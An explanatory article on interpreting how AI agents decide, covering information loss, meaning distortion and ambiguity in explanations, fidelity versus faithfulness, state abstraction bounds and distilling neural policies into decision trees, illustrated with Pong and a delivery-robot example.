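# Information loss and distorted meaning in interpreting how AI agents decide

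## What does it mean to interpret how an agent decides?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a controller that steers a robot, and a language model that edits files on a computer. An interpretation of an agent is a human-readable account of its decision mechanism, which is the computation inside it that produces its actions.

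People need such accounts because most capable agents run on neural networks. Developers specify how these models learn but not what they learn, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Someone therefore has to work out the rule that the finished agent follows, or else train the agent from the start in a form that people can read. Either way, the account that reaches a human is usually much simpler than the computation it describes, and the simplification can go wrong in several ways.

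### Agents and networks

Much of the vocabulary for describing how agents decide comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents and sets out the standard terms. The video game Pong, a simple version of table tennis with two paddles and a ball, can illustrate them.

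At each moment the game is in a *state*, which consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddles. In Pong, the agent's *action* is to move its paddle up, move it down or leave it still. The game then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that is positive when the agent wins a point and negative when it loses one. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps its observations to its actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a|s). Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

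A *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead. V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Some agents learn Q and pick the action with the highest value. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an *observation*. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so programmers usually give the agent several recent frames at once.

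A *neural network* is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. The chain is divided into stages called *layers*. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is its *activation*. In a Pong agent, the input is the pixels and the final output is a score for each action. Everything in between is activations. Anyone with access to the network can print them out, but they explain very little by themselves.

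In an *intervention*, researchers change some of those internal numbers, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and record what happens to the output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single unit in a language model whose number is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. This is only a correlation, but if raising or lowering the number also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, that is evidence that the model uses it. Researchers call a part of the network, with its internal connections, a *circuit* when they claim it is responsible for a behaviour.

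Many current agents are language models that reason in text and call tools, and for them it is less clear what counts as a single decision. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe coding assistants that search a codebase, look up documentation, write a plan, edit several files and run the result, adapting as they go. The output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. In their example, misreading the situation at one step narrows the agent's reasoning two steps later, leads it to choose a poor tool at the fourth step and causes a visible failure only at the seventh. An accurate account of the seventh step would explain why the agent took that action but not why the task failed.

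### Accounts made afterwards and agents built to be read

Researchers usually sort interpretation methods by when the readable account is produced. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives, gives the common definitions. An intrinsically interpretable agent makes decisions using a mechanism that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action) or a short program. Post hoc interpretation applies a separate method to explain the behaviour of a trained agent, typically a large network, without changing the agent. Among the works on readable policies that Saulières tabulates, 54 learn such a policy directly and 34 fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates an opaque agent.

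The same model can be an agent's decision mechanism or a post hoc account of it, depending on how it is used. Suppose an engineer trains a network to play Pong and then fits a decision tree to the network's choices. If the tree then controls the paddle, it is the decision mechanism, and reading it shows how the agent decides. If the network keeps playing and the tree is used only to explain it, the tree is a post hoc account that may or may not describe the network accurately.

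*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high, because they supply their own explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) replies that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc method. Its example is attention, the component of a language model that weights some input words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

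Even a perfectly readable agent needs someone to explain its decisions. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations come about, points out that an intrinsically interpretable model "still needs its relevant result communicated". For a decision tree, for example, someone has to pick the branch that bears on the question, decide how much context to give, and put it into words or a picture. The recipient then interprets the explanation using their own background knowledge, and may understand something the analyst did not mean.

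### From the world to the reader

An interpretation is therefore the end of a chain, and each link works only with what the previous one passed on.

| Stage | In the case of Pong |
|---|---|
| World | The ball, both paddles and the program that moves the opponent |
| Agent's internal representation | Activations computed from a few recent frames |
| Decision mechanism | The arithmetic that turns those activations into up, down or stay |
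| Formal interpretation | A heat map of influential screen areas, or a decision tree |
| Words | "The agent moves its paddle to meet the ball" |
| Reader's understanding | An expectation that the agent will return any ball it can reach |

The agent does the first simplifying, as when a delivery robot plans its route on a map that omits most of the building. The last stage is the user's understanding. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, separate it from the earlier stages by reserving "interpretation" for a representation of the agent's logic and "explanation" for the understanding that a user builds from it. They expect two users to build different understandings from the same interpretation. Other writers use the two words interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that a user who is given a correct representation has understood it correctly.

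### Loss, distortion and ambiguity

*Information loss* occurs when distinctions that matter in the original cannot be recovered from the simplified version. If two different mechanisms would yield the same account, the account has lost the difference between them. For example, a heat map that marks the ball as important looks the same whether the agent moves towards the ball or away from it.

Some information loss is unavoidable. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that an interpretation approximates the true process, so it loses information by definition. Rudin similarly argues that an explanation that captured everything the model computes would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. The loss matters when the missing detail bears on the reader's question. For example, the statement "The agent's move depends on the opponent's paddle" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything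 about how the move depends on the paddle.

*Meaning distortion* is worse than information loss, because the explanation misdescribes the mechanism or leads readers to misunderstand it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case in Pong. Heat maps of network-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect of a competent player. The researchers also built a readable agent that extracts objects from the screen, computes relations between them and chooses its move with a decision tree. The tree showed that this agent acted on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do so because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 99% and an agent can use either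 one to guide its moves.

To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Both the readable agents and the network-based agents dropped to about the level of random play. The heat maps were correct to mark the ball, since they show only that an area has some influence. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) observes of the same case that such a map leads viewers to think the agent takes all the relevant objects into account. The maps did not show how the agent used each object, and viewers filled that gap with a plausible but false explanation.

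*Ambiguity* arises when the evidence supports several incompatible interpretations. Interpretations are incompatible when they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but describe different computations or place them in different parts of the network. For example, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) studied an earlier Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers first concluded that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. A heat map then suggested that, as the agent set up the shot, its choice depended on little besides the position of its own paddle. The researchers came to think that the agent was instead exploiting the fact that the game always unfolds in the same way.

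The recorded games fit both explanations. The agent may be luring its opponent, which requires a computation that responds to the opponent's position, or it may be following a fixed routine that happens to work against this opponent. The two would perform differently against a less predictable opponent. The heat map favours the second explanation, but the findings of Delfosse and colleagues make it hard to treat a heat map as conclusive.

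Information loss often causes ambiguity. A record of behaviour shows what the agent did but not how it decided to do it, so any mechanism that would have produced the same behaviour remains a possible explanation. An account can also be ambiguous without being distorted, because it may be true even when the available evidence is not enough to distinguish it from a rival interpretation.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

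Fidelity and faithfulness are measures of quality that sound alike but differ in practice. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match those of the original. For an agent with a few discrete actions, it can be the share of sampled states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an interpretation describes the computation that produced the behaviour, beyond matching its outputs.

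A surrogate for the Pong agent could be a single rule: move the paddle towards the height of the ball. In ordinary games, the opponent's paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so this rule could agree with the agent in most frames and have high fidelity. It would still be an unfaithful account of an agent that steers by the opponent's paddle. A fidelity score always depends on which states are chosen for sampling, and no number of ordinary games would reveal the problem because they contain few states in which the two rules disagree.

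The terms are not settled, so readers have to check which one an author means. Rosenfeld and Richardson, for example, treat fidelity as an older name for faithfulness. Both differ from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an account. Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is much harder to measure because, even when every activation can be inspected, there is no ready-made description of the agent's reasoning to compare the account with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

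### Predicting, correcting and approving an agent

Someone who has to predict an agent needs to know what it will do in untested situations, where an unfaithful account is most likely to fail. The invisible opponent in Pong is not an isolated case. Blüml and colleagues altered 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for instance by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. They chose simplifications because an agent that fails at a harder game may do so because of the difficulty, while failure at an easier one suggests that it never learned the skill its scores implied. Every type of agent they tested did significantly worse on the altered games overall. In an online study, 128 human players maintained their performance under many of the changes.

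To correct an agent, engineers need to know which part of its mechanism to change. Once Delfosse and colleagues knew that their readable agent was relying on the opponent's paddle, they removed the opponent from the list of objects it could use and trained it again. The new agent could play the game with the opponent visible or invisible. An engineer who had trusted the heat maps would have had no reason to try this.

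The stakes are higher when someone must give approval, because that person may never see the mechanism. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS is a predictor rather than an agent, but the same problem applies to agents. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that the score may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, so the linear model could match the scores while misdescribing how they are calculated. This doesn't settle whether the scores are fair, but it does mean that a court relying on the linear model could be arguing about the wrong input.

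Researchers disagree over how much faithfulness should matter for such people. Zhu and colleagues would judge explanations of agents by whether they help those responsible to predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent a model's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg think usefulness is worth measuring but is not evidence of faithfulness. They illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

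## What information does the agent lose before anyone interprets it?

An agent simplifies its situation before it acts. Anyone who interprets its decisions has to describe that simplified situation, which may lack details that an observer can see.

The losses are easy to count in a made-up example. A delivery robot has a battery level from 0 to 9, and its charger is either near or far, which gives 20 equally likely states. The best rule is to recharge below level 3 when the charger is near and below level 5 when it is far. The robot's program ignores the distance and recharges whenever the battery is below level 4.

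### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about a value before learning it. In bits, it is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the value. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. Entropy is highest when all m possibilities are equally likely, when it equals log m (Chodrow, 2017, *Divergence, Entropy, Information*). The robot's full state therefore has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

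*Mutual information* measures how much learning one value reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero when the two values are unrelated.

| Stage | Possible values | Information about the full state |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 20 | 4.32 bits |
| Battery level alone | 10 | 3.32 bits |
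| Action | 2 | 0.97 bits |

The robot loses one bit by ignoring the distance and much more by reducing the battery level to one of two actions. It recharges at four of the ten levels, so the entropy of its action is −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.97 bits. Someone who sees it head for the charger can rule out 12 of the 20 states but cannot tell which of the other eight it is in.

The robot's choice differs from the best rule in only two states. At level 3 with the charger near, it recharges unnecessarily. At level 4 with the charger far, it carries on when it should recharge.

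Suppose an observer sums up the robot's behaviour as "it recharges when it may not reach the charger". If the best rule defines when the robot may not reach the charger, this description predicts its action correctly in 18 of 20 states, a fidelity of 90%. But a robot following that description would have to tell a near charger from a far one, so the observer has credited this robot with a distinction that its program dropped. An equally short description that is true is "it recharges when its battery is below 4".

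Counting bits would not expose the mistake, because the best rule also recharges in 8 of the 20 states, so its action carries the same 0.97 bits. But someone who already knows the battery level can work out the distance from the best rule's action at levels 3 and 4, which gives them an average of 0.2 bits over all ten levels. The robot's actual choice gives them no information about distance at any level.

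### What later processing cannot restore

By the *data processing inequality*, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), a paper on control, gives the inequality as I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), where X influences Z, Z influences Y, and Y depends on X only through Z. If the robot keeps only its battery level, no analysis of that number can recover how far away the charger was.

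The theorem allows for help from outside the chain. An engineer with a floor plan and a log of the robot's positions can work out the robot's distance from the charger and see that a particular decision was a mistake. The engineer can also set the battery to 4, place the robot near the charger and then far from it, and watch it carry on both times. This shows that the robot ignores distance at that battery level, and it works because the engineer knows the distance independently. Outside evidence can reveal a fact about the world without showing that the agent used it, so whether the agent used it needs a separate test.

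Processing can still be useful to people, because the theorem counts all the information present, however hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that accounts for the observer's limited computing power, and shows that computation can increase information in this sense. For example, a person can use a readable summary of a network's activations even though it contains no more information than the activations themselves.

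### How trained agents lose information

According to *NeSyFS* (2026), when an agent observes only part of the state, traditional reinforcement learning maintains a *belief state*, an estimate of what the agent cannot see, while language-model agents often use their interaction history instead. For example, a robot that passed its charger a minute ago could infer that the charger is near. An interpretation then has to describe what the agent inferred, and that inference may be wrong.

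In a neural network, training also determines which differences between observations the network keeps. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the *information bottleneck* as one way to control this. Training minimises I(O;X) − βI(X;Y), where O is the observation, X is its representation and Y is a chosen target. The first term penalises keeping information about the observation, the second rewards keeping information about the target, and β sets the balance. Training therefore favours discarding information that doesn't help predict the target, even if someone interpreting the agent might later need it.

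A value function also loses information by reducing a whole future to one number. A certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same expected value. An agent that compares only expected values has no reason to prefer the certain reward, so if it chooses that reward, it would be wrong to say it did so to avoid risk. The numbers are also estimates, and an error can make the agent rank a worse action above a better one.

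Finally, the action an agent picks does not show how close the alternatives were. Suppose the robot's estimates at level 3 are 6.1 for recharging and 6.0 for carrying on, while at level 0 they are 3.0 and 0.5. A log of actions shows it recharging both times, although a small change in the estimates would reverse the first decision but not the second. Someone who can read the estimates inside the agent can recover this difference.

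### Which states can an agent safely merge?

*State abstraction* means treating different states as one. It makes hard problems manageable, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects an agent deals with. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds by what the merged states must have in common. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states.

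| What merged states have in common | Is the best plan for the merged problem also best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each merged state | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Planning takes more than knowing the best action in each state, which explains the last row. An agent must also decide which states to head for, and two states can share a best action while one is worth far more than the other. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) gives an example in a small grid world. Merging states by their best action alone leaves only the agent's horizontal position, and a planner using this description produces a worse policy. Keeping the best action's value as well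 preserves the vertical position, and the planner then finds the best policy.

Even the strictest kind can mislead an interpreter. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows that two states with the same rewards and transitions can have different values for an agent that reacts to irrelevant details. For example, two camera images that differ only in that one has a dark background are the same state for the task, but an agent that turns left when the background is dark will behave differently in them. An analyst who merges the two would miss that this agent responds to the background.

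### How much reward can merging cost?

States are rarely identical, so practical methods merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the cost. Their result applies to a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1, which means that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. States may be merged only if, for every action, their values under the best policy differ by at most ε. The merged problem uses weighted averages of the original rewards and transitions. If an agent finds the best policy for the merged problem and follows it in the original, its loss of value from any starting state is at most

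2ε/(1−γ)².

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.02/0.01 = 2. No policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ) = 10, so a difference of 0.01 between merged states could reduce the return by up to a fifth of the maximum.

In the proof, action values in the merged problem can be off by ε/(1−γ), or 0.1. The agent may overrate a poor action by 0.1 and underrate the best by 0.1, so it can choose an action worth 0.2 less than the best action. It can make this mistake at every step, for a total discounted loss of 0.2/(1−γ), or 2.

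The guarantee is useless when the loss it allows exceeds the most that any policy could earn. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it allows a loss of 200 when the maximum is 100. It also applies only to the best policy for the merged problem, which a trained network may not have found.

How much value the agent actually loses depends on the task. Abel and colleagues tried the method on a taxi task, where the agent earns its reward by delivering passengers. Value held steady until ε reached about 0.025, then fell sharply because merging had hidden information the agent needed to complete the task. The decline was gradual in a randomly generated problem with many near-optimal policies.

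### When a harmless loss matters to an interpreter

Another of their tasks shows how an agent can lose information without losing reward. The agent moves left, right or up in a grid and earns rewards only at the top. Moving up is always best, so all the states in a row have the same action values. A grid ten rows high and four columns wide therefore shrinks from 40 states to 10.

An interpreter may need to know about the column even though the agent doesn't. For example, an agent that records only its row could not steer around a fragile object in the second column, and an interpreter couldn't tell this from its perfect score. The interpreter has to know which distinctions the agent dropped, including those that never affected its reward.

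Even an error rate can hide what kind of errors an agent makes. The delivery robot would still choose wrongly in exactly two of the 20 states if it recharged below 3 or below 5 instead of below 4. With a threshold of 5, both errors are unnecessary trips to a nearby charger, but with a threshold of 3, the robot fails to recharge both times when the charger is far away. A reviewer worried about stranded robots would accept a threshold of 5 and reject a threshold of 3.

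### Choosing concepts that preserve decisions

Some agents are built to decide from a short list of concepts that people can read, such as "the charger is far". *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats choosing the list as a problem of state abstraction. The agent treats states that match on every concept as the same state. A concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions.

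Their method picks a fixed number of yes-or-no concepts from a large set. It measures the difference between two states by the largest gap in their action values, and looks for concepts that separate states with large gaps. The bound from Abel and colleagues then limits the loss of value. In tests that kept a quarter of the candidate concepts and assumed each one was detected perfectly, the method beat three simpler ways of choosing in four out of five environments, by margins from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in a pole-balancing task, but it did poorly in Pong.

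The method relies on estimates of action values. Errors of up to δ in these estimates can increase the largest gap between merged states by as much as 4δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the extra 4δ adds 8 to the worst-case bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 10.

The chosen concepts describe what an agent needs to act well, which may differ from what an existing agent uses. For the delivery robot, the method would tend to include the charger's distance, because distance affects whether the robot runs out of power. But the robot's present program doesn't use distance, so an accurate description of that program has to leave it out.

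### What language-model agents carry forward

A language-model agent usually receives its full history of actions and observations at every step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that history the agent needs. They searched for short programs that update a compact record after each step, and gave the model this record instead of the history. The records cut the model's input by up to 71% on text-based household tasks and up to 57% on text-based science tasks, and the researchers found no systematic change in success. The reduction varied widely, and for one family of science tasks the record was slightly longer than the history.

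Chittepu and colleagues required the records to preserve the agent's success rather than its behaviour, since an agent can often complete a task in several ways. They prove that a record that keeps the agent's choices nearly the same also keeps its success rate nearly the same, but that a record can preserve the success rate while changing the choices. An explanation of how the agent decides with its full history may therefore be wrong about how it decides with the compact record, even if it succeeds equally often with both.

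The program for finding and moving an object keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is holding and the current phase of the task. An interpreter can therefore see what past information the model had at each step, but not how the model used it.

Many working systems instead ask a language model to summarise the history when it grows too long. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in simulated apps, where an agent can look up earlier facts again. They compared the agent's likely next actions with those it would choose given the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the latest events word for word, 0.233 when a summary replaced those events, and 0.289 when the researchers left them out.

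In live runs from the same starting point, agents with a new summary also took more actions that were blocked or failed, about 11 more per hundred at the first step. The facts were still available from the apps, so permanent loss cannot explain this. Min and colleagues could not fully separate the other possible causes, which include omissions from the summary, distortions in it and poor use of the information it retained. An analyst who reads the complete log of such a run sees events that were no longer in the agent's context, and can easily attribute a decision to information the agent could not have used.

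### What a capable agent has to keep

An agent can lose only so much information and still be good at many things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is sufficiently competent at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions. The reconstruction procedure repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals. Each choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and many choices together can be used to estimate the probabilities of the environment's responses.

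The error in the reconstructed probability is at most √(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−δ))), where p is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ (now a failure rate) measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If n = 101 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be about 0.006, six times the probability itself. The agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events, including rare accidents.

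The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful reconstruction is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The delivery robot has a single narrow job, so it doesn't have to keep track of distance either.

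One action from the robot carries less than one bit of information, but thousands of well-chosen questions can extract a detailed model from a general agent. A model reconstructed from an agent's choices shows what information its policy contains, but not that the agent consults such a model when it decides.

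## What does a simpler copy of the agent leave out?

Engineers often explain a trained agent by fitting a simpler model to its choices, usually a decision tree or a linear rule, and interpreting that model instead. Researchers call this *policy distillation*. The simpler model can leave out anything the sampled choices don't show and anything its own form can't express.

### Fitting the copy

In the simplest procedure, engineers run the agent, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a tree to the records. But the records cover only situations the agent encounters. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section, which recharges whenever its battery is below level 4, always reaches the charger before the battery falls below level 3. The rule "recharge at exactly level 3" then fits its log perfectly. But if the battery of a copy that follows this rule drops to level 2, the copy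 will keep going without recharging until the battery is empty.

An algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by letting the copy act. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the loop, which runs the current copy, collects the states it reaches, and refits the copy on these and all the earlier data. The original agent labels each new state with the action it would take there. When the robot's copy reaches level 2, the engineers check what the original program would do, find that it would recharge, and add this to the data.

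DAgger treats every disagreement alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a variant called VIPER that gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

VIPER weights each state s by the gap between the agent's expected reward from s and its expected reward after taking the worst available action there. In each round, VIPER adds the newly visited states to the data, draws a training sample in which states with larger weights appear more often, and fits a tree to the sample. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best.

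In the previous section, the robot's estimates for recharging and carrying on were 6.1 and 6.0 at level 3, and 3.0 and 0.5 at level 0. The weight is the difference between the two estimates, 0.1 at level 3 and 2.5 at level 0, so a record from level 0 is 25 times as likely to enter the sample as one from level 3. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly when given the positions of the objects instead of pixels. DAgger's trees were about ten times as large.

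This weighting helps produce a good controller, but it makes the tree least reliable for understanding choices that have little effect on the agent's expected reward. If the robot has a consistent but harmless habit, such as preferring one of two equally good chargers, VIPER gives almost no weight to reproducing it.

### Why small disagreements add up

When actions are discrete, the formula for fidelity is

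F = (1/n) Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)],

where π is the agent, π̂ is the copy, s₁ to sₙ are the sampled states, and the bracket counts 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. A high score is easy to get when one action dominates. If the delivery robot spends 95% of its time at level 4 or above, a copy that never recharges has a fidelity of 95% and soon runs flat.

Rare disagreements can also substantially lower a copy's score because an agent acts many times in a row. Suppose an agent balances a pole perfectly, earning one point per step, and a copy disagrees with it at random, on average once every thousand steps. If any disagreement topples the pole, the copy loses about 19 points on average in an episode of 200 steps and about 70 in an episode of 400. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the copy has twice as many chances to fail and loses more points, on average,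 when it does.

Most disagreements are less serious than this, and a copy can often recover. But each disagreement may take the copy into states the agent would have avoided, where it had less data to fit and is more likely to disagree again. Researchers call this *covariate shift*.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which choosing the copy that disagrees least with the agent means choosing one that performs worse. The agent earns T points in an episode of T steps. One copy always moves left, which matches the agent almost everywhere but misses the move that leads to the reward, so it earns nothing. Another copy always moves right. It disagrees with the agent in a substantial share of the states it visits, but it earns T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. With T = 30 and α = 0.5, the copy that always moves right scores 29.5, compared with 0 for the copy that always moves left.

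### Copying the agent and doing the task well

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that whether engineers should choose the copy that scores best depends on what the copy is for. Bewley builds on the *fidelity-accuracy dilemma*, which the computer scientist Zhou described in 2004 for predictive models. Where the original model is wrong, a copy can either reproduce the mistake, which improves fidelity, or correct it, which improves accuracy. No copy can therefore be both perfectly faithful and perfectly accurate unless the original is perfect.

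For an agent, the counterpart of accuracy is the total reward the copy earns when it acts. If engineers plan to replace the agent with the copy, only reward matters. If they plan to keep the agent and use the copy to understand it, they need fidelity, and a copy that outperforms the agent is a bad result because it may hide the agent's weaknesses. Bewley compares deploying a copy meant for understanding to fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match.

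In Bewley's earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees agreed with the original driver in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Anyone measuring fidelity has to choose which states to measure it on. Bewley lists the states the agent visits, the states the copy visits, and states relevant to a particular question. The states the agent visits are the natural default for explaining it, but DAgger and VIPER train the copy largely on states the copy visits. Bewley therefore doubts that Bastani and colleagues' proofs about their trees carry over to the original networks. A proof that a tree never loses at a simplified Pong is still valid for that tree and useful if the tree itself will play.

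Experiments on video games show how far fidelity and reward can diverge. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted trees and regression models to agents that play MsPacman, a maze game, and RoadRunner, a chase game. One copy was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and turns the sums into probabilities. A follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), added LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft.

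| Copy | Agreement with the agent | Reward when the copy plays |
|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, logistic regression | 82.9% | Well below the agent's |
| RoadRunner, decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly above the agent's |
| LunarLander, decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's |
| LunarLander, logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's |

The first two results are weaker evidence than they look, because Qian and Zhao fitted each copy to very few states: 36 for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner. They had chosen states close to the boundary between two actions. In the follow-up, Qian and colleagues used every state the agents visited in their recorded games. Trees then earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the agent's reward in RoadRunner and matched it almost exactly in MsPacman.

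Those figures cover two of the three training methods. The third produced agents that took the same action in every recorded state of both games, so any copy could match them perfectly and the comparison was uninformative.

More data did not remove the mismatch in LunarLander, where the logistic regression earned about twice as much reward as the agent it was copying. Anyone who judged the agent by this copy would think the agent was much better at landing than it is. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That makes sense for choosing a replacement, but by Bewley's argument, fidelity should come first when explaining the original.

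### Limits of the copy's form

A copy can also fail because its form cannot express what the agent does. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a decision tree approximates the original agent poorly, the extracted policy performs poorly. The next section discusses one alternative, which is to train the tree as the agent from the start.

Linear regression is the crudest example of this problem. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. A linear rule that produces a single number and rounds it to the nearest action treats firing the main engine as halfway between firing the left and right engines. In Qian and colleagues' tests, such copies crashed the lander and had negative total rewards.

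A subtler failure can leave the score unchanged. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying any force between −3 and 3. Their copy is a decision tree that makes at most seven comparisons before choosing a force, so it has at most 128 forces to choose from. An ordinary tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, which makes it bad at combining the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. They therefore gave their tree the sum of the two as an input, which they called "pole urgency".

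The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect score. But the network adjusted its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right. Someone reading the tree would conclude that the agent waits for a threshold and then corrects abruptly, but only the tree does this. The difference would also matter to an engineer, because rapid switching wears out machinery.

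Linear rules with different weights in different regions can keep more of the smoothness. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) starts with one linear rule for all states. It then adds regions where the agent's own value function gives the copy's actions the lowest estimates, and fits a new rule in each.

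On a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one run produced three readable rules. The last was to push right with a force of 1 once the car is well up the slope. Harder tasks needed more rules, on average about 56 for a version of LunarLander and about 117 for a two-legged walking robot. Even with that many rules, the walker's average reward fell from 313 to 226. When the researchers placed new regions at random instead, the walker's copy used more rules, about 364, but earned only 195.

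### Trading size against fidelity

A copy may need to be very large to match an agent closely. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used decision trees to copy networks that steer teams of simulated drones towards targets while exchanging messages. With five drones, trees limited to a depth of 10 agreed with the networks in 91.2% of test cases. At a depth of 15, agreement rose to 97.9%, but each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, each a separate question. Increasing the depth to 20 raised agreement by only another 0.4 percentage points and required about 4,200 nodes.

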